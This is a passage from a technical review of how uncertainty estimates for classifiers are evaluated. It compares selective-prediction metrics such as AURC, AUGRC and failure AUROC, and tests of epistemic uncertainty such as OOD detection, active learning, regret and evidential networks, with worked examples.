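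A model's accuracy limits what any ordering of its answers by uncertainty can achieve. If the model is right on a share $p$ of all cases and answers a share $c$ of them, its accuracy on those answers cannot exceed $p/c$. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit as a first check. In its tests, eight small language models diagnosed patients with very rare diseases, and their first suggestions were right in at most 4.6% of cases. If a model with 4.6% accuracy answers 10% of cases, it can be right on at most 46% of them, so no uncertainty method could reach a target of 50% accuracy on those answers.

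### Four areas

The area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, averages the selective risk over all coverages. With $E_k$ errors among the $k$ most confident of $n$ predictions,

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_k}{k}$$

A lower AURC is better, and network P's is 0.075. Part of any AURC comes from the error rate alone, so excess AURC subtracts the AURC of the ideal ordering, which puts every error last. With three errors in 20, the ideal AURC is 0.016, so P's excess AURC is 0.060.

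Normalised AURC divides this excess by the excess of a random ordering. A random ordering has an expected selective risk of 0.15 at every coverage, so its AURC is also 0.15. P's normalised AURC is therefore $0.060/(0.150-0.016) = 0.45$. Normalised AURC is 0 for the ideal ordering, 1 for a random one, and above 1 for orderings worse than random.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* attributes part of the gap between a real classifier and the ideal to inherently ambiguous inputs, which no ranking could sort perfectly, so the ideal may be out of reach.

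*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) replaces selective risk with "generalised risk", which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, including those the classifier declined to answer. When the clinic accepts 12 of P's answers, the generalised risk is 1/20, compared with a selective risk of 1/12. The area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage, called the AUGRC, is the share of all photographs that the classifier gets wrong and the clinic doesn't refer, averaged over coverages. For P it is 0.056.

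Published AURC values are not always comparable, even on the same data. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the area by the width of its coverage grid, which starts at $1/n$ rather than zero. It also warns that the average AURC of five test folds can differ noticeably from the AURC of the pooled predictions, because each fold had its own temperature. A comparison should use the same formula and the same way of combining folds for every method.

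### Why failure AUROC misleads between methods

Failure AUROC is computed on each method's own errors, so a method that makes the classifier less accurate may raise its score by adding errors that are easy to detect. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point this out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*.

Failure AUROC can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a method misclassifies 100 of 1,000 photographs, and these errors are on average more uncertain than 80% of the correct predictions, so its failure AUROC is 0.80. After a change to the loss, the network misclassifies another 100 photographs, all of them blurred, and these errors are on average more uncertain than 96% of the correct predictions. If the original errors still average 80%, the failure AUROC rises to 0.88, halfway between 0.80 and 0.96, while accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Comparisons on a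 shared backbone have found this combination of high failure AUROC and lower accuracy in evidential networks.

Ashukha and colleagues conclude that the failure AUROCs of different models are not directly comparable. They make an exception for many OOD tests, where every method has to separate the same two sets of inputs.

The problem also disappears when several uncertainty scores share one finished classifier. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) computed five scores from a single frozen ResNet-18, which misclassified 708 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Entropy had a failure AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for the distance from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class. Both scores were evaluated on the same 708 errors, so the gap reflects only how they rank the images. Sharing a backbone does not ensure that methods make the same errors, because the averaged predictions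 of Monte Carlo dropout can differ from those of the plain network even with identical weights.

### Combining accuracy and ranking

When each prediction is either right or wrong, the AUGRC follows from the error rate $e$ and the failure AUROC. If we draw two photographs at random and use the first one's confidence as the threshold, every coverage is equally likely. The AUGRC is then the probability that the second photograph has a wrong prediction and a confidence above that threshold.

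Its prediction is wrong with probability $e$. The photograph that set the threshold also has a wrong prediction with probability $e$, and in that case either of the two is equally likely to be the more confident. With probability $1-e$ the threshold comes from a correct prediction, and the wrong one is more confident with probability $1-\mathrm{AUROC}_f$, where $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ is the failure AUROC. So

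$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = e\left[\frac{e}{2} + (1-e)(1-\mathrm{AUROC}_f)\right]$$

A perfect ranking gives $e^2/2$ and a random one gives $e/2$. The two versions of the retina network score as follows:

| | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.90 | 0.80 | $0.1\,(0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.20) = 0.023$ |
| After the change | 0.80 | 0.88 | $0.2\,(0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.12) = 0.039$ |

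Averaged over all thresholds, 23 errors per 1,000 photographs go unreferred before the change and 39 after it. The less accurate version would need a failure AUROC of about 0.98 to bring its average down to 23.

For a fixed error rate, the AUGRC falls linearly as failure AUROC rises. The two metrics therefore give the same ranking of scores that share a classifier, such as Gogulapati's five.

### The case against AURC

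Jaeger and colleagues had recommended AURC because it takes both accuracy and ranking into account. Two years later, largely the same group argued for replacing it. Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

- It should respond to both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
- Improving either one while the other stays fixed should improve the metric.
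- It should measure ranking quality by how far the ordering is from the ideal, as AUROC does.
- It should work with any confidence score, not only with probabilities.
- It should work with measures of error other than right or wrong.

Log loss and the Brier score only work with confidence scores that are probabilities. Failure AUROC doesn't account for the classifier's accuracy. AURC reflects both accuracy and how well the confidence score ranks correct predictions above errors, but it can get worse when both improve.

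Traub and colleagues demonstrate this with three confidence scores that each rank 20 predictions. Two of the scores have the same accuracy and failure AUROC but different AURCs. The remaining one is worse than the first on both accuracy and failure AUROC and yet has a better AURC. Network P and two further invented networks reproduce the pattern:

| Network | Places of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
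|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11, 13, 15 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.075 | 0.056 |
| Q | 1, 18, 20 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.190 | 0.056 |
| R | 10, 12, 13, 15 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.109 | 0.080 |

Q's most confident answer is wrong, and that one error contributes 0.180 of its AURC of 0.190. The error counts toward the selective risk at every coverage, and it raises the risk most at low coverage, where the average includes few other answers. Q's AURC is worse than the 0.15 of a random ordering, although its failure AUROC is better than chance.

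The same weighting applies to large test sets. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that AURC is a weighted average of the errors. Each error has weight $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of inputs whose confidence is no higher than the error's. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6, nearly seven times as much. In the AUGRC the weight is $G$, so an error at the 99th percentile counts about twice as much as one at the median.

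A single image can therefore change the AURC substantially. On a test set of 10,000 images, an error in the prediction ranked most confident adds 0.00098 to the AURC. The plain wide residual network of Zhu and colleagues had an AURC of 0.0049 on CIFAR-10, so one such error would account for a fifth of a score that size.

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout with the abstention score of Deep Gamblers, a method that trains a network with an option to abstain. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy, a better ranking and a lower AUGRC (0.0044 against 0.0047), but dropout had the better AURC. Much of the AURC difference came from four of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors. The most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC partly measured mistakes in the dataset.

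The team then compared how AURC and AUGRC rank 13 confidence scores on six datasets, averaging each score's rank over 500 resampled versions of the test set. The top three changed on five of the six datasets when AUGRC replaced AURC. Some of this may come from tuning, because the team chose settings for some methods separately for each metric. In the published ranks on the original test sets, the top three differ on three datasets, or on two if the same settings are used for both metrics. The choice of metric still affects which methods look best, but perhaps less often than the five-of-six result suggests.

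### The case for AURC

Herzog and colleagues chose excess AURC over AUGRC as the main measure for their malware detectors because it gives more weight to confident errors. If a detector confidently labels a malicious app harmless, the app won't reach an analyst at any practical referral rate. They also object that two networks can have equal failure AUROCs but different concentrations of such errors, as networks P and Q do.

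Which of those two networks is better depends on how many answers the clinic accepts. If it accepts the two most confident answers, P's include no errors and Q's include one. If it accepts 16 and refers four, P's accepted answers include three errors and Q's include one. The networks score equally on AUGRC because it gives every coverage the same weight. P scores better on AURC because that metric divides by coverage, so an accepted error counts ten times as much at a coverage of 0.1 as at full coverage.

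AURC therefore suits a system that will act on only a small share of its predictions. It is less suitable for a screening programme that refers a fifth of its photographs, because most of the weight falls on coverages the programme will never use. In either case, the evaluator should check the most confident errors by hand, because a wrong label there can decide the result. The same applies to malware, where labels come from antivirus programs and, as Herzog and colleagues note, can change over time.

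In their study, the choice between AUGRC and excess AURC made only a modest difference, as the two had a rank correlation of 0.91. With the 16 confidence scores they tested, a correlation of that size means a score typically shifts about two places in the ranking, which could still change the winner. They also accept that excess AURC depends on the error rate, so they read it alongside the F1 score.

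### "Uncertainty accuracy" in medical papers

Some medical papers instead label each prediction "certain" or "uncertain" by comparing its entropy with a threshold. Uncertainty accuracy is the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. Whata, Dibeco and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *Uncertainty quantification in multi-class image classification using chest X-ray images* to compare Bayesian and dropout networks, and reported 92.6% for an ensemble that separated normal lungs from diseased ones.

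The metric has an odd property. Flagging a wrong prediction as uncertain raises it and flagging a correct one lowers it by the same amount, so

$$\text{uncertainty accuracy} = \text{accuracy} + \frac{\text{wrong flagged} - \text{correct flagged}}{n}$$

If a method flags nothing, its uncertainty accuracy equals its classification accuracy. Flagging some predictions raises the score only if more than half of them are wrong. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 photographs and flags 200, including 80 of the errors. Referring the flagged photographs would reduce the error rate on the rest from 10% to 2.5%. But the uncertainty accuracy would be $0.90 + (80-120)/1{,}000 = 0.86$, lower than the 0.90 the network would get by flagging nothing.

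*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect. On real data, plain Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty accuracy was lower than its accuracy in six of seven comparisons. With one backbone, on photographs of cats and dogs, uncertainty accuracy was 74.5% and accuracy was 83.6%, so dropout flagged about nine more correct predictions than wrong ones per 100 photographs. The cause may be a poor threshold or a poor ranking, and the metric cannot distinguish them.

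Using the same entropy threshold for every method does not make the comparison fair. Models A and B from the earlier examples both have an accuracy of 0.80 and rank the patients identically, but A predicts 0.8 and 0.2 while B predicts 0.99 and 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy is 0.72 for all of A's predictions and 0.08 for all of B's. A threshold of 0.5 therefore flags every patient for A, which scores 0.20, and none for B, which scores 0.80. A scores much lower even though it is well calibrated, and temperature scaling could reverse the result.

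Asgharnezhad and colleagues plot the metric over a range of thresholds, which is better than using one value, but the same threshold can still flag a different number of inputs for each method. It is fairer to flag the same number of inputs for every method and report what share of the method's errors they include. Herzog and colleagues do this with the 400 most uncertain apps of each month, the number their analysts could label. Because some methods make more errors than others, the comparison should also report how many errors remain among the accepted predictions.

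### Matching the metric to the decision

AUGRC is the most suitable single number for benchmarks, which usually compare methods that make different errors before anyone has chosen a threshold. Reporting accuracy and failure AUROC alongside it shows whether a method scores better because of fewer errors or better ranking. Selective risk at a few coverages reveals differences like the one between P and Q. AUGRC counts every error, including those on ambiguous images, unlike the regret-based areas that test epistemic uncertainty.

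Once the use is known, a more specific metric is better:

| Question | Metric |
|---|---|
| Which score best ranks the errors of one finished classifier? | failure AUROC |
| Which combination of classifier and score lets the fewest errors through, if any referral rate is possible? | AUGRC |
| Which is safest if the system acts only on its most confident answers? | selective risk at that coverage, or AURC if the coverage is undecided |
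| Experts can review a fixed number of cases. How many errors remain? | errors among the accepted cases at that number |
| The error rate must stay below a limit. How much can the system handle alone? | coverage at that limit, with a threshold from held-out data |
| Some errors do more harm than others. Which method does the least? | generalised risk with each error weighted by its cost |

When the coverage is known, the area under the curve cannot replace the score at that coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a policy can have a good area because it does well at coverages of 50 to 70%, yet still be the wrong choice at 80%.

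A ranking can also reverse when some errors are more harmful than others. Suppose two networks make errors at the same positions in their confidence rankings, but one misses diseased eyes where the other raises false alarms. Their risk–coverage curves are identical. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that AURC cannot distinguish such systems, and that it can give a strictly better score to a system with lower utility. The same objection applies to AUGRC when it counts every error equally, but its definition allows unequal weights, such as counting a missed disease as nine false alarms. With unequal weights, the formula based on failure AUROC no longer holds, and the evaluator has to compute the area directly.

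Capping the error rate also requires choosing a threshold from limited data. Gogulapati selected thresholds so that a statistical upper bound on the error rate stayed below 5%. With 1,000 labelled images for this step, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images, and a score that combined entropy, maximum probability and feature distance accepted 80.6%. With only 250 images, no threshold on either the combined score or distance alone met the limit. These results come from one training run on one dataset, but they show that a weaker ranking can reduce the number of accepted images much more when labels are scarce.

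Thresholds can also fail after deployment. Herzog and colleagues reset theirs every month using the previous six months' scores, aiming to refer 400 apps. For most detectors, the F1 score was lower on the accepted apps than without any referral, because the detectors withheld correct malware detections along with the errors.

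## Testing estimates of epistemic uncertainty

The labels in an ordinary test set show whether a network's predictions are right, but not how much the network lacked the knowledge to make them. Benchmarks therefore test epistemic estimates indirectly, on tasks that ought to require them, usually detecting out-of-distribution inputs or choosing which inputs to label next. A method can do well on either task without measuring what the network doesn't know, so recent studies have built tests in which the correct epistemic uncertainty is known, at least approximately.

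### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

For an OOD test, the evaluator mixes ordinary test images with images from another source and computes the OOD AUROC. The test assumes that epistemic uncertainty is highest for inputs unlike the network's training data.

Paplhám and colleagues ask which score would do best at this task. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, it is the ratio of the two input densities:

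$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ood}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)}$$

Suppose 5% of a clinic's own images and 40% of the other source's images are blurred. The ratio for a blurred image is then 8, whether the classifier classifies blurred images perfectly or guesses, because the formula does not include the labels or the prediction loss. The ratio also stays the same as the training set grows, whereas epistemic uncertainty should shrink.

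The result can also depend on which unfamiliar images the evaluator picks. Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet photographs distorted at the second of five severity levels. The best method measured how far an image's features lay from those of the training classes. It was the only method fitted with examples of the same distortions, and its advantage disappeared at the third level.

These objections do not apply when the user wants to detect images of a kind the model was not trained on. A clinic that wants to keep photographs of hands away from its retina classifier should choose a method by its OOD AUROC, measured on the kinds of unrelated image the clinic expects to receive.

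### Choosing what to label next

In active learning, a network trained on a few labelled images scores a pool of unlabelled ones. The experimenter obtains labels for the highest-scoring images, retrains the network and repeats the process. On CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled images, added 1,000 in each of nine rounds, and averaged the test accuracy over the rounds.

The best score for choosing a single image to label is the expected reduction in the network's error over all inputs after retraining with that label. Labelling a common type of eye on which the network is slightly wrong could help more than labelling a very rare deformity on which it is badly wrong, because the label for the rare deformity would improve few other predictions. The score therefore depends on the rest of the data and on how the network learns, as well as on the network's epistemic uncertainty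 about the image.

A direct check is to run active learning with the true values of epistemic uncertainty instead of estimates. On seven image datasets with several human labels per image, Paplhám and colleagues could calculate the current network's avoidable error on each image in the pool, and they labelled the images where it was highest. When each new label was the full distribution of annotators' answers, this did about as well as choosing images at random. When the label was only the majority answer, accuracy fell below that of random choice in every run on six of the seven datasets. Ordinary scores from the same network, such as entropy, beat the true values in 79 of 81 comparisons. On a dataset of faces with guessed ages, the true values beat random choice for every method, but a method's own uncertainty estimate usually did better.

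A perfect estimate of avoidable error can therefore fail the active-learning test. The team also compared 31 ways of choosing images for the same network. Methods that led to higher accuracy tended to leave less avoidable error on average, with a rank correlation of 0.76 under log loss. The correlation between accuracy and how well the network's epistemic estimate ranked images by avoidable error was only 0.17.

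### Regret

The avoidable error is called regret. It is the expected loss of the network's prediction minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction for the same input. If $p$ contains the true probabilities and $q$ the network's, the regret under log loss is

$$E(x) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The expected log loss is the sum of the entropy of $p$, which is the aleatoric uncertainty $A(x)$, and the KL divergence between $p$ and $q$, which is the regret. Under the Brier score, the regret is the squared distance between $p$ and $q$.

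Regret is a natural target because common epistemic scores already estimate it. For an exact Bayesian model, the mutual information is the log-loss regret averaged over the rules that the model still considers plausible. The following invented example shows how regret differs from expected loss:

| Eye | True probability of disease | Predicted probability | Expected log loss | Aleatoric part | Regret |
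|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Clearly diseased | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

A system that refers eyes in order of expected loss, highest first, would start with the borderline eye, whereas one that ranks them by regret would start with the clearly diseased eye, where a better network could have helped.

The true probabilities are usually unknown, so Paplhám and colleagues use the distribution of human labels instead, on the CIFAR-10 test set, eight smaller image datasets and the faces with guessed ages. This reference is imperfect because each CIFAR-10 image has only about fifty labels, which gives a frequency near one half a standard error of 0.07. In medicine, disagreement among graders may also differ from the actual probability of disease. Regret also includes errors caused by an unsuitable architecture or unfinished training, which more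 data might not remove. In their experiments, however, more data removed most of the regret. On CIFAR-10, the average log-loss regret fell from 2.19 with 2,000 labelled images to 0.59 with 10,000.

The team scores each method by the area under its regret–coverage curve. They compute this area like the normalised AURC, but rank the images by the method's epistemic estimate and use the average regret of the accepted images instead of their error rate.

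### The best score for abstaining

A user may want to limit both the total loss and the avoidable loss on accepted inputs. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the largest possible coverage within both limits comes from accepting every input for which

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $\lambda$ lies between ½ and 1. The proof assumes that ties in this score have probability zero.

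The argument is easiest to follow when both limits apply to sums over all accepted inputs. Accepting an input uses up $A+E$ of the allowance for loss and $E$ of the allowance for regret. Let $a$ and $b$ be the prices of one unit of each allowance, measured in coverage. An input is worth accepting if it costs less than the coverage it adds, which means

$$a\,(A+E) + b\,E < 1$$

Dividing by $2a+b$ gives the rule above, with $\lambda = (a+b)/(2a+b)$. The regret counts against both allowances, so it never has less weight than the aleatoric part. If only the loss is limited, $b=0$ and $\lambda=1/2$, and the rule rejects inputs by total uncertainty, as in selective prediction. If only the regret is limited, $\lambda=1$ and the rule ignores aleatoric uncertainty.

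The team also built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew every relevant quantity, and used the ideal score for each task to select 20% of the inputs. Even with ideal scores, the selected inputs were largely different. The overlap, measured as the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.26 between selective prediction and the regret task, and at most 0.01 between selective prediction and OOD detection.

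### How the rankings change between tasks

Real methods disagree in the same way. The table gives the CIFAR-10 ranks of eight of the fourteen methods that Paplhám and colleagues compared. DDU, the only one not yet described, measures the density of training data in the feature space of a classifier with spectral normalisation.

| Method | OOD detection, similar images | Active learning | Regret, log loss | Regret, Brier |
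|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| DDU | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Posterior network | 6 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (rate 0.5) | 7 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Mean-field Bayesian weights | 9 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| SWAG | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Across all fourteen methods, the regret ranking under log loss had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with either OOD detection on similar images or active learning, whereas the rankings from two seeds of the regret task correlated at 0.93. The rankings also differed on the eight smaller datasets, where DDU had the best average OOD AUROC, 0.92, but came fourteenth of fifteen on regret when the networks trained on the full distributions of human labels. The ages were a partial exception, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47 between regret and the two kinds of OOD detection.

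The evidential network ranked first on the normalised area, which measures only how well each method orders its own regret. Without normalisation, its area was the largest of the fourteen methods, 0.81 compared with 0.11 for SWAG, because it incurred much more avoidable loss than the others, although it ordered that loss well. The normalised area therefore has the same weakness as failure AUROC when methods make different errors.

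The evidential network's fall to thirteenth under the Brier score depends on the metric used to rank the methods. The regret–coverage area, like AURC, gives heavy weight to the most confident predictions. When the team repeated the analysis with a counterpart of the AUGRC, the network ranked first under the Brier score too. Most other rankings hardly changed.

On CIFAR-10, the regret task also added little information beyond selective prediction. The two tasks' rankings of the methods had a correlation of 0.96, because the networks' expected loss and regret ranked the images almost identically. The tasks ranked the methods differently only on some datasets, mainly when the networks trained on the full distributions of human labels. On one collection of tree photographs, the correlation fell to 0.25. An evaluator who wants a separate test of epistemic uncertainty therefore needs a dataset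 on which loss and regret rank the inputs differently.

### Simulated data with a known answer

One weakness of regret as a definition of uncertainty is that a network can be right by luck. If it predicts correctly in a region without training data, its regret there is zero, even though the data could not have shown that the prediction was right.

Wizgall and colleagues avoid this by averaging over every rule that the data leave plausible. They take the real inputs of 13 tabular datasets and generate the outcomes themselves, by drawing a function from a known prior and adding known noise. Updating that prior on the training sample gives the correct posterior over functions. The epistemic target is the expected excess loss of the network's prediction under this posterior. For squared error it is

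$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl[f(x)\bigr] + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \hat y(x)\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is a function drawn from the posterior and $\hat y(x)$ is the prediction. Suppose the plausible functions put a patient's blood pressure at 130 mmHg on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the network predicts 136. The target is $100 + 36 = 136$ mmHg². If the true function happens to give 136, the regret is zero, but the target is unchanged.

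The study compared 17 regression methods on 312 tasks that varied the dataset, the prior, the noise and the coverage of the training data. The rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The two best methods place a Gaussian process on learned features or latent variables, and one of them is a version of SNGP that also models noise. The evidential network was one of the two worst. Rankings stayed fairly stable across priors, though methods did somewhat better when the data came from a prior like their own.

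Every method's estimate matched the posterior variance better than it matched the full target. The estimates partly captured the uncertainty that remained given the data, but largely missed the target's second term, the network's deviation from the best available prediction. This gap is serious for a shared-backbone comparison because a backbone that is too simple can bias every method's predictions without raising the uncertainty they report.

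The backbone also affected the estimates directly. For methods that estimate uncertainty from the features of a single network, spectral normalisation raised the correlation with the target by about 0.10, and strong weight decay gave at most half that gain. Spectral normalisation made no difference to the epistemic estimates of ensembles or dropout.

Wizgall and colleagues used the same methods to check whether OOD detection can stand in for comparison with a known answer. They trained each method on white wines and tested how well its epistemic uncertainty identified red ones. Red wines lie far from white ones in their chemical measurements, and the OOD ranking closely matched the ranking against the known answer. When the team kept only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the agreement largely disappeared. The ensemble moved to first place, and the evidential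 network rose from last to fourth. The best methods from the simulated tasks could barely tell the wines apart, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.55. One OOD test can therefore rank epistemic estimates correctly while another on the same data source does not.

These simulations cover regression on small tabular datasets. Their evidential network outputs a distribution over the mean and variance of a numeric target, so its poor result is only indirect evidence about Dirichlet heads for images.

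### Dropout where data are missing

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, used a simpler check. They fitted noisy points on a one-dimensional curve, left a gap in the middle of the training data, and compared dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with Markov chain Monte Carlo. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should increase in the gap.

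With 15, 50 or 150 training points, the intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout intervals stayed about equally wide everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, which left out the Bayesian network, dropout's predictions were badly wrong inside a hole in the data, yet its variance there was no higher than elsewhere.

This fits the mechanism described earlier, because neither the dropout rate nor the size of the weights depends directly on how many training points lie nearby. Combining dropout networks from several seeds gave a profile closer to the Bayesian ones, because the networks agreed near the data and disagreed elsewhere. The extra information came from the ensemble, which required several training runs.

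The experiment used networks with two hidden layers and a dropout rate of 0.15 throughout, so it doesn't show how dropout behaves on a large image backbone. The Gaussian process and Bayesian network are themselves models whose intervals depend on their priors. But a method meant to detect missing data should pass a test this simple.

### Epistemic calibration

Another approach extends calibration to the spread of predictions. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) considers two-class models that produce several probabilities per input, such as ensembles. Let $c$ be the frequency of the positive class among all inputs that receive the same collection of probabilities $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_M$. The model is epistemically calibrated if the average squared distance of the $\phi_m$ from $c$ equals their variance.

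Suppose two members predict 0.6 and 0.8, so their mean is 0.7 and their variance 0.01. If $c$ is 0.7, the average squared distance is also 0.01 and the model passes. If $c$ is 0.9, the distance is 0.05 and the discrepancy 0.04. This is the square of 0.2, the calibration gap of the mean, and the same holds in general:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (c - \phi_m)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\phi) + (c - \bar\phi)^2$$

The criterion is therefore ordinary calibration of the mean, checked within finer groups, which can reveal failures that an ordinary check misses. Suppose inputs with a mean prediction of 0.7 are positive 80% of the time when the members agree and 60% when they disagree. If the two groups are equally large, the errors cancel in an ordinary calibration check, but the epistemic version detects both.

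The criterion does not test whether the spread grows where knowledge is lacking. An ensemble of identical members that all predict the base rate satisfies it perfectly, even though its estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere. Hoarau proves a related result, that in an epistemically calibrated model the spread carries no information about the label beyond what the mean provides.

On CIFAR-10, Hoarau compressed the images with an autoencoder, split the problem into ten one-against-the-rest tasks, and grouped predictions into bins to estimate the discrepancy. Dropout and a variant that switches off individual weights did well, and random forests did worst among the methods with a suitable spread. The study did not test evidential or posterior networks. Dropout's good score does not contradict its failure in the data gap, because a constant spread can satisfy the criterion wherever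 the mean is calibrated.

### The case against evidential heads

A more basic objection from theorists is that training does not reward evidential networks for reporting the right amount of epistemic uncertainty. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) set out the general version of this objection and summarise two earlier papers by Bengs and colleagues (2022, 2023).

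Each training photograph has a class label but no label for how wide its Dirichlet distribution should be, so the loss has to determine the width. It can do so in two ways.

Some methods apply the loss to the mean of the Dirichlet distribution. The distributions with parameters (2, 2) and (200, 200) both have a mean of 0.5, so they receive the same loss on every label, which leaves the width arbitrary. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 points, the Dirichlet parameters varied widely with the initial weights.

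Other methods, including the standard evidential network and the posterior network, average the loss over the distribution. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, this average is never lower than the loss at the distribution's mean. The loss is therefore lowest when the distribution has no width, regardless of the size of the training set. In the evidential loss given earlier, the network can always reduce the variance term by increasing the evidence. In the simulations, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs, so the reported uncertainty depended on when training stopped.

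Bengs and colleagues (2022) require epistemic uncertainty to fall as the sample grows and to vanish only in the limit of unlimited data. A distribution that collapses on a finite sample violates the second requirement. In 2023, they extended proper scores to distributions over probabilities and showed that the existing evidential losses are not proper in this sense.

A penalty on narrow distributions prevents the collapse, but then the penalty's weight determines the width. Take the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet, minus $\lambda$ times its entropy, and suppose that a share $c$ of the training labels at some input is "diseased". If the head can choose its parameters freely at that input, the loss is lowest at

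$$\alpha = \left(1 + \frac{c}{\lambda},\; 1 + \frac{1-c}{\lambda}\right)$$

The total evidence is $1/\lambda$, which is 100 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1,000 for $\lambda = 0.001$. The number of training photographs doesn't affect this total, because each additional photograph adds its own penalty. A real network shares its weights between inputs and won't reach this optimum exactly. A posterior network is further constrained, because its densities must integrate to 1.

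To measure the mismatch, Jürgens and colleagues define a reference distribution by repeatedly drawing a new training set of the same size, training an ordinary network on each, and recording how the predictions at a given input vary. In a two-class simulation with 100 to 1,000 training points, the evidential distributions differed substantially from this reference, especially outside the range of the training data. Changing the penalty weight over several orders of magnitude did not fix this. Their theorem for penalised losses is weaker than the simulations suggest. It proves only that some penalty weight gives the wrong distribution at some input, so a good weight may still exist for a particular problem.

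The choice of reference is also open to dispute. Jürgens and colleagues do not regard the reference they use as the one true measure of epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues object that such a reference averages over training sets that might have been drawn, whereas a user wants to know what remains uncertain given the actual training set.

A more practical reply is that many tasks need only a ranking. An evidential network may assign too much evidence to every image and still assign the least to the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues accept this, and suggest that it explains the strong results of evidential methods in OOD detection. The regret results partly support this reply. With one label per training image, the evidential network had the best normalised log-loss area on CIFAR-10 and on seven of the eight smaller image datasets. When the networks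 were trained on the full distributions of human labels, it was best on none of the eight. A vacuity of 0.2 seems to have no fixed meaning, but a comparison may still show that ranking by vacuity is useful for a particular task.

### Do the two estimates measure different things?

Most methods compute aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the same set of predictions. Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether the two estimates differ in practice by measuring the rank correlation between expected entropy (aleatoric) and mutual information (epistemic). On ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that output a distribution. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. They concluded that splitting entropy into these two terms fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

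Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities may be correlated too, because a network often makes its worst errors on ambiguous images. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric part and the regret, both calculated from human labels, had a rank correlation of 0.87. By that standard, the deep ensemble's estimates were too weakly correlated, at 0.77, and dropout's were about right, at 0.89. The estimates of the posterior and evidential networks were still too strongly correlated, at 0.98 and nearly 1.

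Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They correlated the entropy of human labels with the models' epistemic estimates on ImageNet, and concluded that the unavoidable correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is at most 0.45. They also found two scores from different methods, one suited to each kind, with a correlation of only 0.15. But noise in the epistemic estimates would lower the measured correlation with label entropy, so the true correlation could be higher than 0.45. The correlation of 0.15 shows that an OOD detector's score can be nearly unrelated to ambiguity, but it doesn't show that the score tracks regret.

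The 0.87 correlation comes from networks trained on one label per image. This training encourages confident predictions even on ambiguous images, which produces regret on those images. On the eight smaller datasets, the correlation was at most 0.68 even with this training, and it was lower on each dataset when the networks learned from the full label distributions instead.

Wizgall and colleagues' simulations provide a reference that does not depend on human labels. The true noise and the true posterior variance had an average correlation of 0.42. For nearly all methods, the correlation between the estimates was within 0.15 of the true value, sometimes above and sometimes below. When the epistemic target also included the network's deviation from the best prediction, every method's estimates were too strongly correlated, by 0.09 to 0.71. The methods therefore do entangle the two kinds of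 uncertainty, but the amount depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. Methods with little excess correlation were not consistently the most accurate.

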